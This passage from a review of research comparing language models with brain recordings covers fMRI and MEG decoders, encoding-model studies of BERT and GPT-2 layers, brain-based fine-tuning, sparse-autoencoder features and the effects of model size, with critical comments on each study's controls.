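| Input | BLEU-1, Tang and colleagues | BLEU-1, BrainLLM | Word error rate, Tang and colleagues | Word error rate, BrainLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brain data | 0.191 | 0.142 | 96% | 96% |
| Participant 1 | 0.233 | 0.254 | 94% | 92% |
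| Participant 2 | 0.243 | 0.252 | 94% | 93% |
| Participant 3 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 92% | 92% |

The word error rate is the number of changes needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by the length of the true text. Both systems' rates exceed 90%, so neither recovers the wording, and any success is in capturing the gist. The language model used by Tang and colleagues was trained on Reddit stories, which resemble the test story, and that training alone was enough for a BLEU-1 of 0.191. BrainLLM appears to gain more from the scans, but its "no brain data" row comes from an ordinary language model. By the researchers' own argument, that baseline is too low, and some of the gain may come from a storytelling style that the adapter learned in training.

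### Work from 2025 onwards

Recent studies have focused on better data and more modest targets. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording more from each person improves a decoder more than recording more people, because decoders cannot easily account for differences between brains. Its decoder predicts text features directly from the scan, whereas Tang and colleagues inverted an encoding model.

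d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, avoided the slowness of the blood response by using MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. They worked with 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words in three languages. Their system outperformed existing methods and could decode words that were not in its training data. Reading was easier to decode than listening, and MEG easier than EEG. Performance kept rising with the amount of training data. They still describe decoding language from outside the skull as an open challenge.

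EEG signals are so poor that some researchers have stopped trying to recover whole sentences from them. *Brain-CLIPLM* decodes a few keywords and has a language model build a sentence around them, which makes explicit what comes from the brain and what comes from the language model. Its controls suggest that the keywords carry information about the particular sentence beyond what the language model could predict.

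In November 2025, PsyPost reported on a decoder that writes descriptions of what people perceive or recall. It first uses brain activity to predict semantic features from the language model DeBERTa. It then builds a description by repeatedly replacing words with candidates suggested by another model, RoBERTa, until the features of the text match the decoded ones. The decoded features guide every replacement, but the text's fluency still comes from RoBERTa, so this method needs a shuffled-scan control as much as the others do.

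### What successful decoding shows

When a decoder beats proper controls, the brain image contains information about the text. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) stress that this does not make the decoder a model of how the brain processes that information. Suppose, for example, that three voxels represent a number from 0 to 7 in binary, with one voxel for each digit. A linear decoder could recover the number perfectly as 4*a* + 2*b* + *c*, yet no voxel represents the quantity itself. Similarly, recovering a GloVe vector from a scan does not show that the brain stores 300 numbers per word or compares meanings as GloVe does.

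Successful decoding also doesn't show that a region uses the information. Pereira and colleagues repeated their analysis with voxels from one brain network at a time. In experiment 2, the language network alone gave a rank accuracy of 0.70, and even the visual network reached 0.62. A reader's visual system receives the whole sentence as a pattern of light, so a flexible enough decoder could in principle recover the sentence's full meaning from that pattern. Readers might also form mental images of what they read, which could help the decoder. Neither possibility would mean that the visual cortex works out what sentences mean. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis*, which examines decoding from fMRI activity patterns more generally, concludes that the technique is not a reliable guide to what information the brain uses or where.

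Gauthier and Ivanova argue that a claim about representation must also identify the mechanism that produces the information and the later processes that use it to guide behaviour. Tang and colleagues take a small step in this direction. Doctrow explains in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that participants could defeat the decoder by naming animals or silently telling themselves another story while they listened. The sound reaching their ears was the same, so the decoder must depend on activity that changes with what the listener attends to, which makes it less likely that it relies only on the sound of the speech.

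Decoding weights also don't reliably show where information is. Suppose voxel A carries a signal plus noise from breathing, and voxel B carries only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts B from A, so it gives B a large weight although B contains nothing about the text. An encoding model would give B a score of zero. Gauthier and Ivanova recommend that researchers who make claims about the brain also report how much variance their features explain, which requires an encoding model.

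## Interpreting a language model through brain recordings

Researchers can also use an encoding model to study the language model. Decades of experiments have given neuroscientists a rough idea of what many brain regions do, but nobody knows in advance what a given layer does. Researchers hope that what they know about a region will help explain a layer that predicts its activity.

### Reading a layer from the regions it predicts

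Toneva and Wehbe set out the method in 2019. If a layer's activations predict a brain region's activity, the layer and the region share some information, so what is known about the region gives a clue to the layer's contents. Activations mix many kinds of information in one list of numbers, whereas the brain handles different parts of reading in different places and at different times. Predicting each region's activity separately should help distinguish the kinds of information in the activations.

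Toneva and Wehbe took their knowledge of the brain regions from a 2011 experiment by Lerner and colleagues, in which people listened to disconnected words and to longer fragments of speech. Some areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus and the middle and upper temporal lobe, responded consistently across listeners to both. The angular gyrus, the precuneus and parts of the frontal lobe responded consistently only to the longer fragments. If a layer predicts activity in the angular gyrus well, for example, Toneva and Wehbe therefore take this as a sign that the layer carries information spanning many words.

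Toneva and Wehbe used the Harry Potter recordings to compare two predictors from each of four models, a vector for the latest word alone and a vector for the last ten words. The single-word vectors predicted activity mostly in the areas that respond to isolated words. The ten-word vectors from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted activity in nearly all of those areas and in parts of the long-context areas. Toneva and Wehbe infer that these models keep track of both the latest word and its wider context, as one would expect from networks trained to predict a word at a given position. The Universal Sentence Encoder's ten-word vector did poorly in the word areas and predicted activity in much less of the long-context areas. The version they used averages word vectors, a crude way of combining them, and produces one vector for the whole text, so it isn't designed to preserve the latest word.

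Besides the advantage of the middle layers with longer contexts, Toneva and Wehbe found that BERT's first layer behaved unlike the first layers of ELMo and Transformer-XL. When they subtracted the first layer's score from the scores of BERT's later layers, the remaining pattern resembled Transformer-XL's. They suggest that BERT's first layer combines the token vectors in a way that loses longer context.

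Interpreting a language model through brain recordings depends on knowing what the brain regions do. A region can take part in several processes, so activity there does not show which one is under way. Inferring a process from an active region is called reverse inference, and Toneva and Wehbe warn against it. They interpret a match between a layer and a region only if other research has established the region's function in a similar task, or if the layer and a known process explain overlapping variance in the same recordings.

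The researchers tested the second condition on MEG recordings of three people reading the same chapter. A word's length and its ELMo vector both predicted some of the same signal over the visual cortex, starting about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. The word's part of speech and its ELMo vector both predicted some of the same signal over the left frontal lobe at around 200 milliseconds. The researchers already expected ELMo's vectors to contain both kinds of information, so they used this experiment to check the method and learned nothing new about ELMo from it.

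The first condition limits how precise the method can be. The 2011 experiment distinguishes short stretches of language from long ones, but "information spanning many words" could be grammar, topic, plot, or simply position in the sentence. The steady pace of the Harry Potter experiment rules out word rate as an explanation, but not sentence position.

### Replacing learned attention with a plain average

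Toneva and Wehbe then used the recordings to choose a change to the model. A transformer layer updates each token with a weighted average of vectors from the previous layer. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the two tokens' vectors after multiplication by two learned matrices, and *d* is the length of the results. These weights are called attention. The researchers set both matrices to zero in one layer of BERT, which makes every exponent zero and gives each of the *n* tokens the same weight, 1/*n*. They also switched off a third matrix that transforms the vectors before averaging. The attention step in that layer was then a plain average.

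Uniform attention in the deep layers, apart from the output layer, made the activations worse at predicting brain activity. In layers 1 to 6 it made them better for contexts of up to 25 words, which surprised the researchers. If the match with the brain reflects something useful, BERT should also handle language better with uniform attention in an early layer.

To find out, they used 13 tests of grammatical agreement. In one, they hid "is" in "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT preferred it to "are". They report that the altered models significantly outperformed the original on eight tests and equalled it on four of the other five. With uniform attention in layer 11, the change that had most reduced the match with the brain, BERT did no better than the original on 12 of the 13 tests.

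The eight wins are less impressive than they sound because they are split among three altered models. The model with layer 6 changed scored best on four tests, and the models with layers 1 and 2 changed scored best on two each. Of these three, only the layer 6 model beat the original BERT on average, and only slightly. Across the 13 tests, the published accuracies average 88.5% for the original, 88.3%, 88.2% and 88.8% for the models with layers 1, 2 and 6 changed, and 86.2% for the model with layer 11 changed. On one test, agreement inside a relative clause without "that", changing layer 1 raised accuracy from 79% to 83%, while changing layer 2 lowered it to 72%.

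So the recordings correctly showed where BERT could lose its learned attention without harm and where it could not. There is only weak evidence that matching the brain more closely made BERT better at grammar.

### Training a model on the scans

A more direct approach is to change the model so that it predicts brain activity better, then see what else has changed. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) did this with BERT and the Harry Potter recordings in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*. For each brain image, BERT received the 20 words shown before it and produced one summary vector. A linear layer then predicted the activity in the reader's voxels from that vector.

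In the baseline, the researchers trained only the linear layer and left BERT unchanged. In the fine-tuned version, they trained the linear layer for ten passes through the data and then the whole network for another twenty. They held out one scanner run at a time. The fine-tuned models predicted many voxels more accurately than the baseline, especially in language areas.

To check whether fine-tuning had only fitted BERT to one person's noise, the researchers fine-tuned it on the reader whose activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted a new linear layer for each of the other eight readers. The frozen model still beat the baseline, so what BERT had learned applied to other brains. Training first on MEG recordings of the chapter improved fMRI predictions for some readers, but made no difference or worsened them for others.

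The baseline was rather weak because it used the summary vector from BERT's last layer, while middle layers usually predict brain activity best. Training the whole network on almost any related target might have improved this vector, and the study has no control that trained BERT on something other than brain data. The researchers acknowledge this problem for one observation. After fine-tuning, the summary token in layers 8 and 9 paid less attention to the marker that ends a sequence, and they could not tell whether training on brain scans caused this or fine-tuning on any task would have done the same.

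Schwartz and colleagues also looked for the kinds of text that fine-tuning had affected. The prediction error changed by at least 10% for 146 stretches of text and by less for 1,022. Commands and verbs of movement were more common among the 146, but the researchers call this analysis preliminary. On GLUE, a set of standard language tests, two brain-trained versions mostly scored within about 1.5 points of the original model. The largest gain was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.4% in one version but only to 62.0% in the other. The researchers conclude only that training on brain data did no harm.

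### Changing what the model learns from text

Other researchers leave the scans out of training and use them only to evaluate the trained model. In *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, Aw and Toneva asked whether learning to summarise books aligns a model more closely with readers' brain activity. They compared four models designed for long inputs (BART, LED, BigBird and LongT5) with versions trained further on BookSum, a collection of book chapters with human-written summaries. The chapters average more than 5,000 words and the summaries about 500, and none of the chapters comes from the Harry Potter series.

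All four models matched the Harry Potter recordings better after the summary training. The gains appeared with 20 to 1,000 words of context but not with one to five. Both the original and the retrained models predicted the recordings best with about 500 words. The layers that improved differed between models. In BigBird, for example, they were layers 6 to 14 of 32, while in LongT5 they were layers 8 to 12 of 12.

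The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations, starting with the possibility that the models had become better at predicting words. They froze each model, trained a new output layer to fill in hidden words on three-quarters of the chapter, and tested it on the rest. After summary training, BigBird and LED were worse at this, BART was about the same, and only LongT5 had improved. To check whether exposure to novels was the cause, they also retrained the original models on the BookSum text without the summaries. BART trained to summarise news articles matched the brain hardly better than ordinary BART, so learning to summarise is not enough.

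Aw and Toneva conclude that the models had gained a deeper understanding of the text. Their controls support a narrower claim, that training on book summaries adds something useful for predicting these scans beyond skill at predicting words. The match improved more for images recorded when the text mentioned characters than when it mentioned emotions or movements, which fits the idea that the models learned to follow characters. But the chapter repeats the same few names, so it is a narrow test of that idea, and the news control covers only one of the four models.

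Merlin and Toneva (2022) tried to separate skill at next-word prediction from everything else in three small GPT-2 models. They scrambled the word order of each 20-word input, which keeps the individual words but disrupts phrases and prediction. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on three of the chapter's four runs, which improves its predictions for the fourth.

Scrambling lowers a model's match with the brain by an amount *D*. The researchers assume that word order does not affect word-level information, so

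D = D(next word) + D(other)

where the second term covers anything else that depends on word order, such as grammar. They chose a stage of the fine-tuning at which scrambling hurt next-word prediction about as much as it did in the original model. If the match rises in a straight line with prediction skill, the next-word terms cancel:

D(tuned) − D(original) ≈ D(other, tuned) − D(other, original)

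The difference was positive in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus for all three models. Merlin and Toneva take this as evidence that the match in those regions depends on more than predicting the next word, and they suspect that it also depends on information about groups of words.

The subtraction is fragile because its terms may not cancel. Next-word prediction and brain match had a correlation of 0.61 in the study's data, so a straight line accounts for only about 37% of the variation. Statistical significance was hard to reach because the eight readers varied so much. All three models belong to one family and the researchers tested them on the same recordings, so the agreement between them is weak confirmation. The effect shrank as the models got larger.

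A simpler comparison in the same study is more persuasive. Even with scrambled input, the fine-tuned GPT-2 predicted the next word better than the original did with normal input, but it matched the brain worse. The researchers also found that training GPT-2 on the rest of the chapter, without any scans, improved its match with the held-out run. Some of the gain in Schwartz and colleagues' experiment could therefore have come from BERT adapting to the chapter's text.

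### Removing a property from the activations

If a property of language contributes to the match between a model's activations and brain recordings, removing it from the activations should lower the score. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (Oota, Gupta and Toneva, 2022) tested six properties in BERT, with recordings of 18 people listening to one story from the Narratives collection. The properties were sentence length, the depth of the grammatical tree, the sequence of main phrases, the tense of the main verb, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was singular or plural.

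To remove a property, they fitted a regression that predicted the activations from the property's label, then subtracted the prediction:

**R** = **W** − **Tθ**

Here **W** holds BERT's activations for the story's 8,267 words, **T** holds each word's label, and **θ** holds the fitted weights. No linear mapping can extract information about the property from the remainder **R**, so the encoding model, which is linear, can't use the property.

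They checked the removal with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the activations. In layer 6, a probe identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 95% accuracy before the removal and 55% afterwards. For tree depth, which had three categories, accuracy fell from 79% to 42%.

Removing any one of the six properties significantly lowered the match in every layer. Removing a random label had no significant effect, which suggests that the subtraction itself did not cause the drop. But this control is weaker than it looks, because the random label had a new value for each word, and such fast changes largely average out within an fMRI image. Most of the real properties have the same label for every word in a sentence, so they change slowly, as the fMRI signal does. A random label for each sentence would have been a closer comparison.

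Oota and colleagues also asked which properties explain why middle layers match the brain best. For each layer, they measured how much removing a property reduced the probe's accuracy and how much it reduced the match with the brain, then correlated the two drops across layers. Over the whole brain, the correlation was about 0.45 for both the sequence of main phrases and tree depth, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the other four properties. They conclude that grammar has the most influence on the pattern across layers. Kauf and colleagues found word meaning far more important than word order. The two findings could both hold, because a property can affect the differences between layers while contributing little to the overall match with the brain, and the studies used different recordings.

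The researchers point out that the subtraction also removes anything that correlates with the property in the story. If past-tense sentences tend to describe action, removing tense also removes some information about action. A substantial match remained even after they removed all six properties, so most of what BERT shares with these listeners' brains must be something other than those properties.

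### Training a model to lose its match

Merlin and Toneva went further in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) and tried to remove everything in a model that helps predict brain activity. They used BERT, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, with the Harry Potter recordings and the reading half of the Moth Radio Hour data.

Each model had two outputs during training. One predicted words as usual, and the other, a linear layer, learned to predict the voxels from the model's activations. Training normally adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, but the researchers reversed the sign of the adjustment as it passed from the linear layer back into the language model. The linear layer therefore learned to predict the voxels, while the language model learned to make its activations less useful for predicting them. The researchers call the result a brain-misaligned model.

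They trained a control model in the same way but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer corresponded to the text. They compared a pair of models only if the two predicted words about equally well and the control matched the brain significantly worse. For BERT on the Harry Potter data, the pairs for six readers met both conditions.

They then tested both models on more than 200 language datasets, covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the model's activations with six random seeds, and counted a win if one model scored significantly higher. The control model won significantly more often overall. The result was clear for BERT and Llama but fell just short of significance for GPT-2 on the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055), and was inconsistent for GPT-2 on the Moth data, where the training had removed less of the match.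 Averaged across all combinations of model and brain dataset, the control model won more often in each of the five areas, but none of those differences was significant by itself.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but their control does not support so strong a claim. The control used scans in random order, which have no systematic relation to the text, so the control model had little to unlearn. The misaligned model had to lose whatever information about the text predicts a reader's brain activity, which probably includes word frequency, sentence boundaries, grammar and topic. A model without that information would do badly on language tests whether or not the information also predicted brain activity. A fairer control would remove an equally predictable signal with no connection to the brain, such as one computed from the text itself.

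Other damage could have gone unnoticed. The researchers checked word prediction only on short sequences from the scanned stories (20 words in the Harry Potter data), and finding no significant difference there does not show that the models were equally good elsewhere. Counting wins also doesn't measure how large the differences are, since a tiny but consistent gap counts as much as a large one.

The opposite experiment, training models to match the brain better, has more practical interest. These models outperformed the control in every setting, most clearly on grammar and meaning. But the control's own training may have harmed it, so the unmodified model is a better comparison. The brain-trained models did better than the unmodified model in most settings and worse in some. BERT was significantly better than the unmodified model when trained on the Moth data, but not when trained on the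 Harry Potter data.

### Which words the match depends on

Newer methods try to identify what the match depends on without altering the model. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, traced this match to individual words in the input. Their main method, integrated gradients, moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how much each word changes the output, so the words' scores sum to the total change. They applied it to the error in predicting a brain image, using up to 640 words of context for each word, and to the error in predicting the next word. They then compared the two sets of scores in five models with one to two billion weights.

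The overlap between the two tasks is the number of words important for both divided by the number important for either, where a task's important words are the smallest set that accounts for a given share of its total score. If each set has ten words and they share three, the overlap is 3/17, or 0.18. For the words that accounted for the top 10% of the score, the overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The same activations therefore serve the two tasks in different ways. Next-word prediction relied on words at the very end and the very beginning of the context, and mainly on grammatical cues. Brain prediction relied on a broader range of recent words and gave more weight to meaning and story content. About 28% of the semantic features belonged to the words that accounted for 60% of the brain-prediction score, compared with 13% for next-word prediction.

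Some of the contrast comes from the method. Each brain prediction combines the words from four images, 16 words in the Harry Potter data, because blood flow responds slowly. This would broaden the range of important words even if the brain responded only to the latest one. The semantic figure is also higher partly because brain prediction spreads its score over more words, which then cover more features. And since most of a voxel's signal is noise, the error that the method traces back to the words is mostly noise too. Proietti and colleagues checked the scores by masking the top-ranked words. They also repeated the analysis with fewer images per prediction, and the low overlap and the greater weight on meaning remained. Some results did depend on the attribution method. Llama-3.2-1B showed regularly spaced peaks that disappeared with a method that smooths out noise.

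### Features with names

The other new approach replaces the activations with features that people can interpret. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of the features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as questions or descriptions of places.

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute applied the method to brain images of eight people, taken in a scanner with an unusually strong magnet while they heard 200 varied sentences three times each. They turned the 2,304 activations in a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B into about 32,000 sparse features, selected a few for each voxel, and added surprisal as a separate predictor. With an average of 18 features per voxel, the resulting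 encoding model predicted the responses about as well as the full activations did.

In some voxels, which respond strongly to sentences that are hard to process, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as the whole language model did. In voxels that respond to abstract or concrete content, the model's features improved predictions a lot, and the features involved were largely the same in all eight people. For example, a feature for places and scenery lowered the predicted response in 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels. Within the language network, frontal regions depended more on surprisal and temporal regions more on content, a difference also found in two further datasets.

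The researchers also concluded that Gemma seems to share the broad organisation of its activations with the brain, not the fine detail. Their autoencoder orders its features from general to specific, and the voxels in the language network relied disproportionately on the 128 most general ones, 0.4% of the total. They checked that the specific features were active in these sentences, but a regression fitted to 200 sentences is still unlikely to detect the effect of a feature that matters in only a few of them. One of the two most common features mainly tracks how many tokens a sentence has. Because all the sentences had the same number of words, this feature is in effect a measure of how rare the words are, which can be computed without a language model.

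Guo (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, sorted the features of GPT2-XL and Llama-3.1-8B into linguistic categories and found that semantic features alone recovered 94% of the peak encoding score. Categories overlap in what they predict, so another category, such as grammar, might also recover a large share alone, not just the remaining 6%. Only a joint regression can show what each category contributes.

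Studies using sparse features also disagree about how much language regions differ. Lepori and colleagues found that features chosen for one region of the language network worked about as well in other regions as in their own (average scores of 0.50 and 0.51). *Back to the Feature*, a 2026 study of ECoG recordings from people listening to a story, reports distinct sets of features for the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri, and for the moments before and after a word begins. According to that study, regions look alike in analyses of ordinary activations because each activation mixes several meanings. The disagreement may come from the recording methods, because ECoG can separate moments that a sentence-long fMRI average merges. The selection method could also contribute. Both studies used the lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated features more or less arbitrarily,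 so two regions can get different features that carry the same information.

Kolling and Toneva instead started with 65 properties of meaning, such as "face", "path" and "unpleasant", and had four language models rate each word of a set of podcast stories on all of them. They then measured how much of the variance in brain recordings from seven people listening to the stories the ratings and LLaMA2-7B each explained, and how much of that they shared. Across the whole brain, LLaMA2-7B explained 3.9% of the variance and the ratings explained 2.8%. LLaMA2-7B also explained nearly all of what the ratings explained, and this shared part was 71% of LLaMA2-7B's total.

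This suggests that most of what LLaMA2-7B shares with these listeners is fairly ordinary meaning. But the researchers added up the ratings of all the words in each image, so the totals also reflect how fast the speaker was talking, and the analysis had no separate word-rate feature to control for this. Two of the four models that did the rating also belong to the Llama family. Removing the most important property, "number", reduced the shared part by only about 3%. Removing the top 20 together reduced it by 27%, more than the 17% sum of their separate effects, because related properties can stand in for one another.

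### What the recordings add to ordinary probes

Probes are cheaper than brain scans and much more accurate. Oota and colleagues used probes to predict properties such as tense or number from BERT's activations, with accuracies of about 70% to 97%, while encoding models typically explain a few per cent of the variance in a voxel. For any property that researchers can label in a text, a probe shows more clearly whether a layer contains it.

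Toneva and Wehbe argue for using brain recordings because the most interesting aspects of language, such as high-level meaning, are hard to turn into a labelled test. A reader's brain must represent these aspects somehow, so the recordings can replace the missing labels. But interpreting a match between a model layer and a brain region requires a label for what the region does, and neuroscientists usually get those labels from experiments that contrast labelled conditions. If a region is known only to respond to long context, a match with it can show only that the layer is related to long context.

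The newer tools partly avoid this problem by labeling the model's features, but they also change the direction of the inference. When a sparse feature for emotions predicts a voxel's activity, the researchers already know what the feature means, so they learn something about the voxel. Lepori and colleagues state that their first aim is to interpret the brain.

Brain recordings can suggest which of the information in a language model matters to people. A probe can show that BERT encodes the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, but not whether readers' brains respond to anything similar. Oota and colleagues combined probing with brain recordings and found that tree depth was more closely tied to the match between BERT and brain activity in temporal and frontal language areas than in the posterior cingulate cortex.

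Researchers can also use brain recordings to find changes to a model that they would not otherwise have tried, then check with ordinary language tests whether the changes help. One such change, making attention uniform in BERT's early layers, brought almost no overall gain. Training on brain data is the most promising use, and Merlin and Toneva cite earlier work in which it improved a speech model's performance on tests of meaning. To show that the brain data caused the improvement, researchers would need to compare them with another training signal of the same size, such as reading times or labels from a parser. None of the experiments here includes that comparison.

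### How much depends on one chapter

Many of these findings come from the same eight or nine readers of the Harry Potter chapter.

| Finding | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Uniform attention in BERT's early layers improves the match (Toneva and Wehbe) | Harry Potter only |
| Fine-tuning BERT on one reader helps to predict others (Schwartz and colleagues) | Harry Potter only |
| Training on book summaries improves the match (Aw and Toneva) | Harry Potter only |
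| The match depends on more than next-word prediction (Merlin and Toneva, 2022) | Harry Potter only |
| Brain prediction gives more weight to meaning than next-word prediction does (Proietti and colleagues) | Harry Potter only |
| Brain prediction and next-word prediction rely on different words (Proietti and colleagues) | Harry Potter and Moth Radio Hour |
| Losing the match harms performance on language tests (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) | Harry Potter and Moth Radio Hour |
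| Removing any of six properties lowers the match (Oota and colleagues) | One story from Narratives |
| LLaMA2-7B shares most of its match with 65 properties of meaning (Kolling and Toneva) | Podcast stories, seven listeners |

The first five findings can't confirm one another the way separate experiments would, because any oddity in the scans or the text would affect every study that used them. For example, the scans might contain a drift that happens to follow the plot, and the text's small cast makes a few names unusually important.

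The studies in the table also share an author, Mariya Toneva, and other groups have done little to replicate them. The closest comparison from another group is probably Gauthier and Levy's decoding experiment on the Pereira sentences, in which fine-tuning BERT on standard language tasks mostly worsened the match to the brain recordings.

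## Comparing models by size, training and prediction skill

Retraining one model and scoring it again isolates the effect of a single change. More often, researchers compare finished models that differ in several ways. Larger models usually have wider layers, are trained on more text and predict the next word better, and any of these differences could raise their encoding scores. Schrimpf and colleagues reported a link between next-word prediction and encoding scores, but it disappeared among contextual models when Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages. Longer recordings from other experiments allow a better test.

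### Prediction skill

Caucheteux and King reported in 2022 that models that predict words better also match the brain better. In the same year, Pasquiou and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*. They trained GloVe, recurrent, GPT-2 and BERT models on the same text with the same vocabulary size, then used them to predict the brain activity of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*, holding out whole scanner runs for testing.

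Training raised the average correlation by 0.015 for GloVe, 0.031 for the recurrent network, 0.044 for BERT and 0.045 for GPT-2. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was a poor predictor of this correlation. The GPT-2 models predicted text better than the recurrent networks on average but matched the listeners' brain recordings less closely. More rounds of training did not always improve the match.

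Within one type of model, extra layers improved both perplexity and the match with brain recordings. Pasquiou and colleagues gave the regression all the layers at once, so a deeper model also supplied more predictors. Their untrained models suggest that the extra predictors did not cause the better match. Going from one layer to four barely changed the match for the untrained BERT and recurrent networks and lowered it for the untrained GPT-2, but raised it by 0.02 for the trained GPT-2. None of these models had more than four layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about large ones.

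Yang and colleagues looked for the link between prediction skill and similarity to brain recordings within a single model, multilingual BERT, by reading out a word prediction from each of its 12 layers. The predictions improved with depth, most sharply at the last layer, but the middle layers best matched the listeners' brain recordings.

### Size and the amount of brain data

The strongest evidence that larger models predict brain responses better comes from Antonello and colleagues, who used recordings of three people listening to 20 hours of podcasts each. They compared the best layer of each of six OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged across the cortex, rose by about 15% from the smallest model to the one with 30 billion parameters. They also report a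 gain of 4.4% for each tenfold increase in size, which would add up to only about 11% over that range. This second estimate may be lower because it includes the largest models, whose scores had levelled off.

More brain data helped much more. Each tenfold increase in the number of training stories raised the smallest model's score by 122%. A group that wants better predictions should therefore scan the same people for longer before switching to a larger model. The amount of text used to train the language model may matter too. The best LLaMA model scored about 5% higher than the best OPT model, and Antonello and colleagues suspect this is because LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion.

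Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that scores levelled off at a much smaller model size. They used brain recordings of nine people listening to Moth Radio Hour stories and three families of models, Qwen2.5, LLaMA-3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters had the same brain score, 0.07 higher than that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

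This early plateau may be a property of the recordings. The regression used 3,737 training images and four delayed copies of each activation, so it had more predictors than images for any model with more than 934 activations per token. The models also saw at most 20 words of context, so a larger model's skill with long texts could make little difference.

Oota and colleagues also compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely or deleting the smallest weights. Most methods hardly changed the encoding scores, even when separate tests showed that the compressed models had lost information about grammar and discourse. Models with large differences in linguistic skill can evidently get similar encoding scores.

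### Is it size or the number of predictors?

A wider model gives the regression more input features, which may raise its score regardless of what the model has learned. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) tests this by comparing each trained model with an untrained copy of the same size. The trained model's advantage shrank as models grew, and fell to zero at a few billion parameters on most datasets. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) present this result as a challenge to the claim that larger models match the brain better.

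The result is a good reason to distrust a simple plot of score against size, but it does not show that larger models learn less that is relevant to the brain. The better the untrained copy predicts, the less variance is left for training to explain. Suppose that 10% of a voxel's variance is predictable. If a small model explains 2% untrained and 5% trained, training adds 3 points. If a large model explains 7% untrained and 8% trained, training adds only 1 point, even though the large trained model predicts best. Untrained networks predict brain activity largely through sentence length, position and repeated words, and a wide network may capture these features more completely.

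How well untrained models predict brain responses also depends on the recordings. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared nine models with brain responses to natural speech and found that the untrained versions predicted them very poorly. Antonello and colleagues concluded from a plateau in their results that extra width can be harmful. They did not score untrained copies of their models, so it is unknown how much of their 15% gain came from training.

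### Why surprisal gets worse as models grow

Surprisal shows the opposite trend with model size. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) calculated each word's surprisal using 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. They combined this single number with the word's length and position in the sentence to predict activity in the language networks of 78 people listening to stories. The larger the model, the worse its surprisal predicted the held-out recordings (p < 0.01).

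The same trend appeared with the Pereira sentences (p < 0.05), but this evidence is weaker. When Lin and Schuler averaged the recordings across participants, the trend remained significant for the stories but not for the Pereira data. They also represented each Pereira sentence by the surprisal of its last word, which, unlike that word's activations, measures only how expected the word was.

Earlier research on reading times offers an explanation. Large models are trained on so much text that they predict rare words, especially nouns and adjectives, much better than people do. Suppose that three words take a reader 1, 5 and 9 units of effort, and the third is "clarinet". A small model might assign them surprisals of 1, 6 and 10 bits, which correlate almost perfectly with the effort. A large model trained on many articles about woodwind instruments might assign 1, 5 and 3 bits, and the correlation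 drops to 0.5. A regression can't correct this, because it scales every word's surprisal by the same factor and can't raise the value for "clarinet" alone.

With activations, the regression can assign weights to thousands of numbers. A middle layer of the large model may still encode how rare "clarinet" is, and the regression can give that information a large weight and give little or none to whatever makes the model's predictions unlike a reader's. Surprisal therefore tests whether the model's predictions resemble a person's, while activations test whether the model contains any information that helps predict brain responses. As models grow, their predictions about words can become less human even as their activations become better at predicting brain responses.

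### What instruction tuning was said to do

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on example tasks and good responses so that it follows requests. Aw and colleagues compared eight original T5 and LLaMA models with 17 instruction-tuned versions and reported that tuning raised the match with brain recordings by 6.2% on average. The gain was 6.9% on the Pereira data, 8.0% on the Blank stories and 3.8% on the Harry Potter chapter.

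Their published scores, averaged over the three datasets, show that the gain is concentrated in a few models.

| Original model | Correlation before tuning | Correlation of tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0.135 | 0.153 |
| T5-base | 0.162 | 0.161–0.163 |
| T5-large | 0.141 | 0.165–0.177 |
| T5-XL | 0.183 | 0.193–0.201 |
| T5-XXL | 0.246 | 0.239–0.240 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.226 | 0.223–0.235 |
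| LLaMA-13B | 0.220 | 0.225–0.229 |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.227 | 0.232 |

The eight tuned versions of T5-small, T5-large and T5-XL account for nearly all of the average gain. The other nine tuned models improved by less than 1% on average. Aw and colleagues also tuned four GPT-2 models but left them out of the main analysis because they performed close to random on tests of reasoning and knowledge. All four matched the brain slightly less well after tuning.

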